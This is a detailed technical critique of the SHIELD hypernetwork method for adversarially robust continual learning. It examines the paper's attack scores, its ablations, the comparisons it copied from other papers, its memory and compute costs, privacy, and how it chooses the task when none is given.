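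The same test supports the AutoAttack scores on the digits. AutoAttack made nearly all of HNET's correct answers wrong, so it clearly works on networks that a hypernetwork generates. SHIELD scored 79.76%, which is 76 points higher than HNET and strong evidence that SHIELD's training makes the digit networks more robust.

The scores on photographs are harder to explain. When Krukowski and colleagues compared rules for shrinking the Interval MixUp boxes, they ran every attack on models from a single seed, so differences between seeds can't explain an odd order of scores. On Split CIFAR-100, the model that used the linear rule scored 63.89% under AutoAttack, 62.9% under PGD and 46.99% under FGSM. If PGD had a radius of 4/255, it should have done at least as much damage as FGSM, but the model scored 16 points higher under PGD. If PGD had a radius of 1/255, AutoAttack searched a larger box and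 should have done more damage, but the model scored a point higher under AutoAttack.

The problem is larger on Split miniImageNet. The model with the linear rule scored 60.08% under AutoAttack and 56.16% under FGSM, although both attacks are listed with a radius of 2/255. With the quadratic rule, the AutoAttack score was 59.2% and the clean score was 55.2%, which is impossible if both scores come from the same network and images.

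There are several possible explanations:

- FGSM may have used a radius of 4/255 on Split miniImageNet, as it did on TinyImageNet. Krukowski and colleagues attribute SHIELD's low FGSM scores to a mismatch between the training and attack radii, but on Split miniImageNet the listed radii are both 2/255.
- AutoAttack is slow, and they may have run it on only some of the test images. That could easily shift a score by a point.
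- The standard AutoAttack tries nine wrong classes for each image, while a task in Split miniImageNet has only four. They would have had to adapt it, and the supplement does not describe how.

The 59.2% may also be a copying error.

None of this is likely to erase SHIELD's lead on Split miniImageNet. If FGSM really used a radius of 2/255, SHIELD's robust accuracy at that radius is at most 54.1%, its FGSM score, and DGP's is at most 32.1%, which is 22 points lower. The lead would be in doubt only if AutoAttack and FGSM both missed many adversarial examples for SHIELD but not for DGP.

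The Split CIFAR-100 results are less conclusive because SHIELD's lead over DGP disappears at the larger radius. SHIELD scored 26.5 points higher than DGP under AutoAttack at 2/255 but 1.5 points lower under FGSM at 4/255. FGSM is a weak attack and may overstate DGP's robustness. But SHIELD trained at 1.28/255, so its robustness may also drop quickly beyond that radius. Testing both methods with AutoAttack at 4/255 and 8/255 would distinguish between these explanations.

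Krukowski and colleagues plot accuracy under FGSM only up to twice the training radius. On Permuted MNIST the plot stops at about 5/255, a quarter of the AutoAttack radius, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls to chance as the radius grows, as it should under a working attack.

### How much the interval loss adds

SHIELD's interval loss covers the worst case in each box during training. Krukowski and colleagues tested its contribution on Split CIFAR-100 by changing κ, the weight of the ordinary loss. They kept Interval MixUp in all three versions, apparently including the one with κ = 1, which has no interval loss and so amounts to HNET with ordinary MixUp. The scores are averages of two runs.

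| Training loss | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM | Clean | Clean backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only (κ = 1) | 56.58% | 58.94% | 45.54% | 64.55% | −8.39 |
| Half and half (κ = 0.5) | 63.08% | 62.39% | 46.48% | 67.45% | −0.41 |
| Interval only (κ = 0) | 61.24% | 60.1% | 45.01% | 64.93% | +0.06 |

Without the interval loss, SHIELD scores 56.58% under AutoAttack, 20 points more than DGP. The interval loss adds another 6.5 points, about a quarter of SHIELD's total lead over DGP on this benchmark. Under FGSM at 4/255, it adds less than a point.

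Even those 6.5 points may come mostly from less forgetting. Without the interval loss, the method lost 8.39 points of clean accuracy on earlier tasks, much more than the full method. Its clean accuracy on tasks it had just learned, calculated from its final accuracy and backward transfer, was about 72%, compared with 68% for the full method. It kept 88% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. If it had forgotten nothing and kept the same share, its AutoAttack accuracy would have been about 63%, the same as the full method's.

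This calculation is rough, but it suggests an easy experiment with a higher hypernetwork penalty β and no interval loss. The penalty controls how strongly SHIELD protects old networks, so raising it might reduce forgetting on its own. The ablation doesn't test this because it changes only κ. It is also not clear why the interval loss reduces forgetting so much. It may produce networks whose answers change less when the hypernetwork reproduces their weights with small errors.

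The results on TinyImageNet also suggest that the interval loss adds only a little at small radii. After 40 tasks of five classes each, the scores were:

| Method | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNET | 46.37% | 45.3% | 49.17% | 63.83% |
| SHIELD, Interval MixUp | 51.78% | 52.83% | 52.36% | 64.33% |

On TinyImageNet, HNET kept nearly three quarters of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, despite having no defence. SHIELD scored 5.4 points higher, but each method had only one training run. On Split miniImageNet, SHIELD's AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 3.08 points over two runs. If scores on TinyImageNet vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, so the 5.4-point gap could be partly due to chance.

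HNET's resistance here is hard to reconcile with the FGSM plots, in which Krukowski and colleagues found that its accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 and Split miniImageNet dropped steeply even at small radii. MixUp could explain why the version with κ = 1 did better on Split CIFAR-100, since it is the main difference between that version and HNET, but it can't explain HNET's own score on TinyImageNet. Full AutoAttack scores for HNET with the task known, with and without MixUp, would help separate these effects.

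The interval loss matters much more on the digits than on the photographs. Plain SHIELD, which doesn't use MixUp, reached 80.91% under AutoAttack on Permuted MNIST, while HNET fell to about 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The AutoAttack radius for the digits is ten times the one for photographs, and an undefended network has little resistance to attacks of that size. On the photographs, where the radius is 2/255 and each task has five or ten classes, many correct answers seem to survive without a defence.

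### Scores from a different paper

Krukowski and colleagues copied the published scores for DGP and the other methods in their main comparison rather than rerunning them. This is common practice, but it makes any difference in training or testing look like a difference between methods.

Krukowski and colleagues also changed a table they copied from Ru and colleagues. The original table lists higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images for every method on Split CIFAR-100, so they assumed the two column headings were reversed and swapped them.

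Swapping the headings is probably right. Adding back the accuracy each method later lost gives its average accuracy on tasks it had just learned. For all eight methods, this average is between 69% and 73% in the column headed FGSM and between 59% and 64% in the column headed clean images. A working attack can't raise accuracy for every method, and with the headings swapped, accuracy is lower under attack, as expected. However, Ru and colleagues write that DGP did slightly worse than GPM on clean images, which is true only with the original headings. They may have written that sentence from the mislabelled columns.

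If the swap is right, DGP's clean accuracy would be 9 points higher than GPM's instead of 5.7 points lower, so there would be no loss to attribute to DGP's extra constraints. The AutoAttack scores would stay the same, but DGP would keep only 54% of its clean accuracy under that attack, slightly less than GPM's 59%.

Swapping the headings is less favorable to SHIELD. Its clean accuracy is almost equal to DGP's after the swap, but would be 19 points higher with the original headings.

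Krukowski and colleagues swapped the accuracies but left the backward transfer values in place, so DGP's loss on clean images should be 6 points, not 13. That is still far more than SHIELD's loss of 0.41 points.

They also list backward transfer for DGP and the other methods on Split miniImageNet, but Ru and colleagues say they did not compute it there because most methods soon fell to nearly random accuracy. It isn't clear where the listed values come from. A curve of average accuracy would not be enough, since calculating backward transfer also requires the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it.

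Much of SHIELD's lead over DGP on Split CIFAR-100 is unrelated to forgetting. DGP's final score and its 12-point loss on earlier tasks imply that its AutoAttack accuracy averaged about 47% on tasks it had just learned. Even without any forgetting, DGP would have been 16 points behind SHIELD's final score. Those 16 points must come from differences in the defence, the networks, the training or the way each group ran AutoAttack.

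The groups trained their networks very differently:

| | DGP | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Input gradient regularisation | Interval bounds, with or without Interval MixUp |
| Optimiser | SGD | Adam |
| Training on Split CIFAR-100 | 100 epochs per task | 200 epochs per task |
| Training on Split miniImageNet | 20 epochs per task | 50 epochs per task |
| AlexNet on Split CIFAR-100 | Dropout, no biases, two hidden layers of 2,048 units | Batch normalisation, biases, no dropout, layers of 100 units |

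Any of these could affect both clean and robust accuracy. On Split miniImageNet, SHIELD's clean accuracy is 18 points above DGP's, which suggests its networks learned the tasks better. Part of SHIELD's lead under AutoAttack follows from this.

The defence DGP relies on for robustness, a gradient penalty, may also have been weak on photographs. Ru and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 50 on the digits but only by 1 on the photographs. The best value depends on the network and the data, so the two values aren't directly comparable. But DGP's low robustness on tasks it had just learned suggests that a stronger defence would help.

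### The comparison with AIR

Krukowski and colleagues also compare SHIELD with AIR, Zhou and Hua's method for learning to resist new attacks on the same images. The comparison uses CIFAR-100 in three stages: clean images, then FGSM attacks, then PGD attacks. Krukowski and colleagues ran SHIELD with three seeds and copied the other scores.

| Test images | SHIELD | AIR | EWC | No protection against forgetting | Published upper bound |
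|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.25% | 47.08% | 48.35% | 42.01% | 45.33% |
| FGSM | 28.36% | 27.34% | 22.54% | 22.30% | 30.23% |
| PGD | 27.82% | 23.04% | 16.59% | 17.80% | 21.25% |

SHIELD scores almost 5 points higher than AIR under PGD, 1 point higher under FGSM and slightly lower on clean images. It also scores more than 6 points above the "upper bound" under PGD, so that bound is not a limit on every possible defence.

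This comparison is weak evidence about forgetting. SHIELD never trains on attacked images, so all three stages give it the same images and classes, and it has nothing new to learn. AIR has to adapt to FGSM and PGD in turn without losing what it learned before. SHIELD's result does show the advantage of a defence that doesn't depend on a particular attack, but a single network trained once with interval bounds would have the same advantage.

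Krukowski and colleagues also used a 10-layer version of AIR's network to fit their hardware. They don't say whether SHIELD received the stage number at test time, which would identify the attack. The stage number would make little difference if SHIELD's three generated networks are nearly identical. They also don't state SHIELD's training radius, and the comparison doesn't include AutoAttack.

With 100 classes to choose from, SHIELD correctly classifies fewer than half of the clean images and 27.82% of those attacked with PGD. Its higher score of 63.08% on Split CIFAR-100 comes from a test with ten possible answers, a known task and a radius of only 2/255.

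### Missing baselines

The most useful missing comparison is with a separate robust network for each task, which would forget nothing. SHIELD also gives each task its own weights, and its clean accuracy falls by less than half a point over ten tasks on Split CIFAR-100. Its scores should therefore be close to those of ten separate networks trained with the same interval loss. Any gap would show how much accuracy is lost by generating the networks from shared weights. A small gap would mean that SHIELD outperforms DGP mainly because it uses a separate network for each task instead of a shared one.

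HNET with adversarial training is nearly as important. It would keep the hypernetwork and replace only the interval loss, which would show whether interval bounds are a better defence than training on PGD images. Adversarial training usually gives higher accuracy under attack than certified training does. If that is also true for hypernetworks, the case for SHIELD would depend more on its certificates than on its attack scores.

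Neither the preprint by Krukowski and colleagues nor the supplement to the conference version includes these two comparisons, or DGP with interval training or with the networks that SHIELD used. The closest comparison is with the EWC version, which changes the method for preventing forgetting but keeps the interval loss. EWC was one of the weaker methods in the tests by Ru and colleagues, so beating it doesn't show that a hypernetwork is better than the best alternatives.

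## What each approach costs in memory and computation

Krukowski and colleagues write that SHIELD needs no replay buffer and no full copies of the model, which fairly describes the memory each extra task requires. In a reduced version of their Permuted MNIST model, a new task adds one embedding of 96 numbers, or 384 bytes at four bytes per number. But most of the memory use is fixed, because the hypernetwork is there from the first task, and it can be much larger than all the networks it generates combined.

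### When separate networks are smaller

A hypernetwork that outputs all $N$ weights of a target network in one call needs $h$ connections and a bias for each weight, where $h$ is the number of units in its last hidden layer. Its output layer therefore has $(h+1)N$ parameters, while separate networks for $T$ tasks have $TN$. If we ignore the hypernetwork's earlier layers, which are much smaller, it saves memory only when there are more than $h+1$ tasks, regardless of the target network's size.

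The reason is clearer if the output is written as a sum:

$$\theta_t=b+a_1(e_t)\,v_1+\dots+a_h(e_t)\,v_h .$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_k$ contains the weights leaving that unit, and $b$ contains the biases. Each of these $h+1$ vectors is as long as a full target network. The hypernetwork stores them all and mixes them in different proportions for each task. Any ten networks can be written as one network plus nine differences, so nine hidden units would be enough for ten tasks, but they would take as much memory as storing ten copies. More hidden units may make training easier, but they would use even more memory.

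The reduced Permuted MNIST model has two hidden layers of 50 units in its target network, and layers of 100 and 50 units in its hypernetwork. With 32 by 32 images, the sizes are:

| Part | Weights and biases |
|---|---|
| Target network, first layer | 51,250 |
| Target network, second layer | 2,550 |
| Target network, output layer | 510 |
| **Target network, total** | **54,310** |
| Hypernetwork, first two layers | 14,750 |
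| Hypernetwork, last layer (51 × 54,310) | 2,769,810 |
| Ten task embeddings | 960 |
| **Hypernetwork and embeddings, total** | **2,785,520** |

The total matches the 2.8 million that Krukowski and colleagues report. They don't state the image size in their supplement, but the original 28 by 28 digits would give only 2.2 million. Ten separate copies of the target network would have 0.54 million weights, about a fifth as many. The hypernetwork is smaller than separate copies only from the 52nd task.

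The reduced Split CIFAR-100 model has 5.6 million weights. About 118,000 of them are in the embeddings and the hypernetwork's first two layers, which implies a target network of about 107,000 weights. Ten copies of the target network would have 1.07 million weights in total, again about a fifth of the hypernetwork's size.

Krukowski and colleagues compare these models with those of Ru and colleagues, which have 2 million weights on the digits and 5.5 million on Split CIFAR-100. They conclude that SHIELD can be made similar in size to standard models, although it is still 40% larger on the digits. Ten copies of SHIELD's target networks would be smaller than either.

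The models in the main experiments have a similar disadvantage. The supplement describes no chunking, and without it the ratio depends only on the width of the last hidden layer and the number of tasks:

| Benchmark | Last hidden layer | Tasks | Hypernetwork compared with separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 100 units | 10 | 10.1 times as large |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 50 units | 10 | 5.1 times as large |
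| Split miniImageNet | 50 units | 10 | 5.1 times as large |
| TinyImageNet | 100 units | 40 | 2.5 times as large |

On Permuted MNIST, the main target network would have about 331,000 weights and the hypernetwork 33.4 million, which would take 134 MB. The entire MNIST training set takes 47 MB, and all ten tasks use its images with their pixels reordered.

SHIELD also uses full copies during training. Its pseudocode generates every old target network before a new task starts and compares later outputs with theirs. It therefore needs nine old networks in memory while learning its tenth task. It can discard them afterwards, so the claim that it avoids full copies holds only between tasks.

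### How chunking changes the balance

A chunked hypernetwork generates the target network in pieces of $C$ weights each, so its last layer needs $(h+1)C$ weights. The reduced Permuted MNIST network would need 28 pieces of 2,000 weights. With 32 numbers to identify each piece, the hypernetwork and its embeddings would have about 122,000 weights instead of 2.8 million. That is less than a quarter of the weights in ten separate networks, and fewer than separate networks would need for three or more tasks.

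Von Oswald and colleagues tested how small the hypernetwork can be, without adversarial attacks. They divided the number of weights in the hypernetwork and embeddings by the number in one target network. On ten shuffled-digit tasks, accuracy stayed about the same as this ratio dropped well below 1, then fell more steeply. A hypernetwork smaller than a single classifier could thus replace ten of them. The ratio in the chunked example above is 2.2, which leaves plenty of room to shrink the hypernetwork.

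Robust networks may be harder to compress, because small errors that don't affect clean accuracy can still weaken robustness. Krukowski and colleagues report no results for a chunked SHIELD, so HNET's memory savings and SHIELD's attack scores come from different models.

After training, one could generate all ten networks of the reduced digit model, store them in 2.2 MB and delete the 11.1 MB hypernetwork. Learning a new task would then require a separate network or the old hypernetwork. Keeping only the hypernetwork adds computation at test time, because generating a digit classifier takes about as many multiplications as classifying 51 images. If the task changes with each image, storing the generated networks would be much faster.

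### Images and directions in bytes

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values of one byte each, so a buffer of 2,000 images takes 6.1 MB, and the buffer of 5,120 images that Mi and colleagues used takes 15.7 MB. The 5.6 million weights of the reduced SHIELD model take 22.4 MB as 32-bit numbers, enough space for about 7,300 images, or 73 per class. A replay method must also store its classifier, but on small images a hypernetwork doesn't necessarily use less memory than a buffer.

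A replay buffer needs more memory when the images are larger. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 151 kB, so 2,000 of them take 301 MB, though compression would reduce this considerably. A hypernetwork's size doesn't depend directly on image size, but classifiers for larger images often have more weights for it to generate.

DGP's stored directions take at most $m^2$ numbers for a layer with $m$ inputs. On the digit sequences, that is at most 0.26 MB for the only shared layer. The separate first layers take much more memory. Ten of them have 2 million weights in total, which account for nearly all of DGP's reported size. Including the stored directions, DGP needs only about a fifth less memory than ten separate copies of the same network.

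On Split CIFAR-100, DGP's largest pool of stored directions belongs to the layer connecting the two hidden layers of 2,048 units. This pool can hold up to 4.2 million numbers, or 16.8 MB, in addition to the network's 22 MB. Krukowski and colleagues compare only learnable weights, so their comparison omits this pool. If the pool were half full, DGP would need at least 30 MB, more than the reduced SHIELD model. The exact amount depends on the threshold that Ru and colleagues set for keeping directions.

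The limit on the size of DGP's pool depends only on the width of the layers, so it doesn't grow with the dataset. Krukowski and colleagues argue that DGP's storage makes it impractical for modern architectures as well as large datasets. Wide layers do need large pools, but in a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the pool never has more numbers than the layer has weights. An unchunked hypernetwork with 50 units in its last hidden layer stores 51 numbers for every weight it generates.

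The other single-network methods need less memory. EWC can store an importance value and an old value alongside each weight, which triples the network's storage. FLAIR keeps one frozen copy of the network during training and none afterwards.

### Masks and low-rank corrections

A mask is a list of bits that records which weights a task uses. At one bit per weight, 32 masks take the same space as one full copy of a network with 32-bit weights. PackNet prunes the network after each task and trains the freed weights on later tasks. The weights used by an old task stay fixed, so its robustness doesn't change.

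For SHIELD's CIFAR classifier, a mask would take about 13 kB and a full copy 430 kB. The shared network may have to be larger to leave room for every task. Even if it were ten times the size, the network and ten masks would together take 5.6 MB, a quarter of what the reduced hypernetwork takes. HyperMask generates its masks instead of storing them, but without chunking it would need $h+1$ weights for every mask entry and lose the advantage of one-bit storage.

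Low-rank corrections add the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights. For a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, a correction of rank $r$ needs $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. A rank-8 correction to a layer of 2,048 by 2,048 weights has 32,768 numbers, less than 1% of the original. For a layer of 50 by 50 weights, a rank-8 correction has 800 numbers, or 32% of the original, so the saving is greatest in large networks.

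Corrections also work well only if the tasks have enough in common. On Permuted MNIST, each new task shuffles the pixels, and the simplest solution is to reorder the first layer's weights in the same way. The difference between the old and reordered weights can have a rank of up to 50, which a rank-8 correction can't reproduce. A network pretrained on photographs is a better starting point for learning new groups of photographs.

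*Low-Rank Adaptation in Multilinear Operator Networks for Security-Preserving Incremental Learning* (2025) combines low-rank corrections with GPM's stored directions. It uses networks built from polynomials, which can process encrypted data and give the same outputs as on the original data. "Security" here means data confidentiality, so the method addresses a different threat from adversarial changes to an image.

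CLASP, the image-generation method from 2026, uses a hypernetwork to generate only the low-rank corrections, so the factor of $h+1$ applies to far fewer weights. With 50 units in its last hidden layer, an unchunked hypernetwork would need about 214 million weights to generate a full layer of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, but only 1.7 million to generate a rank-8 correction, which is fewer than the 4.2 million in the layer itself. The same approach could make SHIELD much smaller, but its networks would have to remain robust with only low-rank differences between tasks.

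### Computation during training

Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes to find the attacked images and one more to update the weights. Interval bounds need two forward passes, one for the centre of the box and one for its radius. SHIELD adds a third for the clean logits. Counting each forward pass together with its backward pass, the costs per batch are roughly:

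| Training method | Passes per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 2 |
| SHIELD's interval loss | 3 |
| Adversarial training with 7 PGD steps | 8 |
| Adversarial training with 10 PGD steps | 11 |

The hypernetwork penalty can use up much of this saving, because each update on task $t$ also generates the networks for all $t-1$ earlier tasks. In a fully connected target network, generating the weights takes about $h+1$ multiplications per weight, and a forward pass on a batch of $B$ images takes $B$ per weight. SHIELD's main digit models have $h=100$ and $B=128$, so generating one network takes about 0.8 times as many multiplications as a forward pass.

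On the tenth task, the nine old networks need about seven passes, more than twice as many as the interval loss. Including the current task's network, SHIELD needs about 11 passes, the same as ten-step adversarial training of an ordinary network. Averaged over all ten tasks, it needs about seven. These are counts of multiplications, and actual times depend on how well the hardware runs them in parallel. In convolutional networks, each weight is used at many positions in the image, so classifying the images takes a larger share of the computation.

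The total number of old networks generated over a whole sequence grows with the square of the number of tasks. The average per update is 4.5 for ten tasks, 19.5 for 40 and 49.5 for 100. Von Oswald and colleagues limited each update to 32 old tasks, which reduced the average for their 250-task sequence from 124.5 to about 30.

DGP's computation also depends on how many directions it has stored. In a fully connected layer, projecting each update with $k$ stored directions takes about $2k$ multiplications per weight, in addition to the decompositions after each task. With 128 directions and a batch of 128 images, the projection takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the layer.

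Krukowski and colleagues report these training times for SHIELD:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 38 minutes |
| Rotated MNIST | 10 | 36 minutes |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 10 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Split miniImageNet | 10 | 9 hours 21 minutes |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 5 hours 16 minutes |

The SHIELD experiments ran on RTX 4090 and A100 graphics cards, but the paper doesn't specify which card ran which experiment. It also gives no times for the other methods, so we can't tell from the table whether SHIELD trains faster than DGP or adversarial training. Training on TinyImageNet took less time than on Split miniImageNet, despite having four times as many tasks. One likely reason is that TinyImageNet used a batch size of 128 instead of 16, which means an eighth as many updates for the same number of images.

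The reported times also leave out the search for good settings. The options listed for Split CIFAR-100 give 2,160 combinations, and trying each one once at the reported speed would take about 196 days on a single GPU. Each trial also needs data from every task, which a system that deletes old data would no longer have.

Interval bounds save more computation in testing. Certifying an image takes two forward passes, while Square Attack, one part of AutoAttack, can take 5,000 by itself. Krukowski and colleagues averaged their AutoAttack scores over only two training runs because AutoAttack takes so much computation.

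### Which approach is cheapest

The next table compares how much storage each approach needs after training the reduced digit classifier, which has 54,310 weights. The buffer contains 2,000 images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and the chunked hypernetwork is the one from the earlier example.

| Approach | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchunked hypernetwork | 11.1 MB | 11.2 MB |
| Separate networks | 2.2 MB | 21.7 MB |
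| One network and a buffer | 1.8 MB | 1.8 MB |
| One network and rank-8 corrections | 0.6 MB | 4.2 MB |
| Chunked hypernetwork | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
| One network and a mask per task | 0.3 MB | 0.9 MB |

The approaches would differ in accuracy. A network this small may not have room for 100 masks, and 2,000 stored digits are only 20 per task in a sequence of 100 tasks.

For ten tasks and a small classifier, separate networks are a strong choice. They take 2.2 MB, need no penalty during training and keep exactly the robustness they had when they learned their tasks. A chunked hypernetwork makes more sense when there are dozens of tasks, or when the classifier is so large that even a few copies take too much memory. Its computation then also has to be limited, for example by using only a random selection of old tasks. An unchunked hypernetwork is smaller than separate networks only for sequences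 much longer than those used to test SHIELD.

Masks and low-rank corrections take the least memory and computation when one large pretrained network already has most of the features the tasks need. If the law allows keeping the images, a buffer of small ones takes little memory, though adversarial training on them adds computation. DGP saves little memory on the digits because it keeps separate first layers. It makes more sense in networks where those layers are small and most weights are shared.

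### What remains after the data is deleted

Krukowski and colleagues say that avoiding buffers, gradient logs and model snapshots ensures privacy. Deleting images prevents anyone from copying them out of a buffer and may satisfy a rule against keeping them, but the weights can still reveal something about the images the model was trained on.

The best-known evidence comes from membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training set. A network is often more confident on images it trained on than on new ones, and an attacker can use this difference without access to the training set. These attacks have worked on ordinary classifiers, especially overfitted ones. Robust training may increase the risk because it fits the network to a region around each training image. Krukowski and colleagues don't test SHIELD against membership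 inference.

If someone can tell from the first task's network who was in its training data, they can also tell from a hypernetwork that reproduces its weights exactly, even years after the data is gone. Deleting the task's embedding may not help, because someone with the hypernetwork could search for another embedding that produces a similar network. If each task has its own independently trained network, deleting that network removes everything learned from the task's data. But removing a task from a hypernetwork requires changing its shared weights, a problem that *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* addresses.

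Krukowski and colleagues also raise a privacy concern about DGP's stored directions. In GPM, the first layer's directions are combinations of old images or image patches, and a direction computed from a single image would be a scaled copy of it. Directions computed from hundreds of images mostly capture patterns that many of those images share. DGP stores no directions for the first layer, so its pool describes only the network's internal features. Those features may still carry private information, as may the weights that SHIELD preserves. A direct comparison would run the same membership inference attack on both methods, just after the first task and again after the last.

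## When the model is not told the task

SHIELD and HNET regenerate each network from its task embedding, so they need the task number to select the right embedding. Without it, a system that has learned ten tasks has ten classifiers, each with its own prediction, and must select one.

Training does little to prepare the model to decide which task an image belongs to. Each generated network learns from one task's images and divides all its probability among that task's classes. A network for cats and dogs has no output for "neither", so it will classify a ship as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence.

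### Choosing the most confident network

Krukowski and colleagues make the choice using entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. If the network for task $t$ gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, its entropy is

$$\psi_t=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. To classify an image, the system takes these steps:

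1. The hypernetwork generates the network for every task from the stored embeddings.
2. Each network classifies the image and turns its logits into probabilities.
3. The system computes the entropy of each network's probabilities.
4. It picks the network with the lowest entropy and outputs that network's most likely class.

The method assumes that the right network will be the most confident one. An attacker can exploit this without fooling the right network. Suppose the first task is to tell cats from dogs and the second to tell ships from lorries. Each input has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a picture of a cat is (0.5, 0.2). The cat network computes the score $4x_1$ and the ship network computes $6x_2$. Each turns its score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for "cat" or "ship". The attacker can change each value by up to 0.1.

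| Input | Cat network | Entropy | Ship network | Entropy | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.5, 0.2) | 88% cat | 0.37 | 77% ship | 0.54 | Cat |
| Attack on the cat network only, (0.4, 0.2) | 83% cat | 0.45 | 77% ship | 0.54 | Cat |
| Attack on the choice, (0.4, 0.3) | 83% cat | 0.45 | 86% ship | 0.41 | Ship |

In the last row, the cat network still gives the right answer with 83% confidence. But the attacker has made the ship network slightly more confident, so the system uses the ship network instead.

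The system can also choose the wrong task without an attacker. Doubling the ship network's weight from 6 to 12 wouldn't change any of its decisions between ships and lorries, but its entropy on the original picture would fall to 0.29, and the system would label the cat a ship. SHIELD's loss has no term that makes confidence comparable between tasks, so the system could choose a generally overconfident network for images from all the other tasks.

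### Scores without the task number

Krukowski and colleagues tested SHIELD and HNET after the last task without telling them which task each input came from. They counted an answer as correct only if the system picked both the right task and the right class, so random guessing would score 2% on Split miniImageNet and 1% on the other three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM |
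|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | SHIELD | 97.46% | 79.76% | 97.21% | 77.76% |
| | HNET | 93.97% | 3.96% | 89.16% | 12.02% |
| Rotated MNIST | SHIELD | 42.32% | 36.9% | 39.12% | 12.01% |
| | HNET | 38.64% | 7.77% | 31.86% | 3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | SHIELD | 23.11% | 15.17% | 13.08% | 9.8% |
| | HNET | 21.15% | 10.57% | 13.47% | 11.91% |
| Split miniImageNet | SHIELD | 19.16% | 12.66% | 9.65% | 9.53% |
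| | HNET | 12.84% | 2.06% | 4.33% | 6.19% |

Each score is an average over as many training runs as in SHIELD's main experiments.

SHIELD performs almost as well on Permuted MNIST without the task number as with it. With the number, the version with Interval MixUp scored 97.96% on clean images and 80.08% under AutoAttack. The task is easy to infer because each task shuffles the pixels differently. MNIST digits have a black border, and each shuffle moves those black pixels to different positions. A bright pixel in a position that is always black in task 7 shows that the image is not from task 7. The wrong network is usually less confident than the right one because the image resembles noise rather than the images it was trained on.

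Rotated MNIST has the same digits and the same ten answers, but clean accuracy falls from 98.32% to 42.32% when the model is not told the task. Since the right network is almost always correct, the system must be choosing the right task only about 43% of the time. A 7 looks much the same at two slightly different angles, and the networks for both angles may give confident predictions. The wrong network may classify the 7 correctly, but the scoring rule counts this as an error, so the system may classify digits correctly more than 42.32% of the time.

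Photographs are closer to what a real system would face. On these benchmarks, SHIELD loses about two thirds of its clean accuracy when it isn't given the task number, falling from 67.45% to 23.11% on Split CIFAR-100 and from 62.67% to 19.16% on Split miniImageNet. If the right network were as accurate on the images that reach it as it is when the task number is given, the system would be finding the right task about a third of the time, compared with a tenth by guessing.

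In the class-incremental setting, SHIELD scores higher than HNET under AutoAttack on all four benchmarks, by 10.6 points on Split miniImageNet and 4.6 points on Split CIFAR-100. Krukowski and colleagues describe the class-incremental results as strong robustness, but on Split CIFAR-100 SHIELD scores slightly lower than HNET under PGD and 2 points lower under FGSM. The interval loss trains each network to resist attacks on its own classes, but it does not protect the choice between networks.

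### What the attack targeted

In their supplement, Krukowski and colleagues specify that the system always infers the task from the attacked image, but not whether the attacks targeted only the classifier for the image's true task or the whole system, including the choice of classifier. Their pseudocode covers only the classification steps. Readers could confirm the attack's target in the released code.

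The difference matters because a white-box attacker knows how the system chooses and can cause an error by changing that choice. In the two-task example, an attack on the cat network alone lowers the first input value but leaves the second unchanged, because that network ignores it. The system still answers "cat", so a test using this attack would wrongly count the image as robust.

A test of the whole system has to look for both kinds of mistake. To attack the choice for an image from task $s$, an attacker could maximise

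$$\psi_s(x+\delta)-\min_{j\ne s}\psi_j(x+\delta)$$

over all changes $\delta$ within the radius. If the result is positive, another network has become more confident than the right one. Picking the lowest entropy is an abrupt switch, so a gradient computed through the final answer covers only the network currently in use. An attacker who works with the entropies directly can also see how to make the other networks more confident. The search could target each wrong task in turn, much as AutoAttack targets each wrong class.

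The scores on Rotated MNIST suggest that AutoAttack did not target the model's choice of task. SHIELD scored about 83% under both FGSM and AutoAttack when given the task number, but 12.01% under FGSM and 36.9% under AutoAttack without it. FGSM had a slightly larger radius (25/255 against 20/255, if the settings matched the main experiments), but this made little difference when the task was known.

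A likely explanation is that the two attacks treat images they fail to break differently. FGSM changes every image, so even when the right network still recognises the digit, the change can make that network less confident and cause the system to send the image to another network. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image if none of its attacks succeeds. If it targeted only the right network, it would have left most of the digits unaltered, and the system would have chosen the task for those digits from clean images.

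This explanation fits Split CIFAR-100 less well. There, AutoAttack lowered SHIELD's accuracy by 7.9 points without the task number but only 4.4 points with it. If both tests used the same networks, and the attack targeted only the right network and left an image unaltered when it failed, the drop could not have been larger without the task number. Krukowski and colleagues may have used different networks or a different attack for the two tests.

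Any successful attack counts against a defence, regardless of what it targeted. AutoAttack's results therefore show that SHIELD's robust accuracy on Rotated MNIST without the task number is at most about 12% at the FGSM radius. An attack designed to change the model's choice of task might lower it further.

### Why certificates for each network do not cover the choice

In their conclusion, Krukowski and colleagues describe SHIELD as the first method to show substantial certified robustness in the class-incremental setting. However, they define a certificate by comparing the logits of a single network. The certificate proves that this network's prediction is the same for every image in the box, but not that the system will select that network for all of those images.

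In the two-task example, both networks have certificates at a radius of 0.1. The cat network's score is at least 1.6 throughout the box, so it always answers "cat". The ship network's score is at least 0.6, so it always answers "ship". The system's answer still changes within the box because the system switches from one network to the other.

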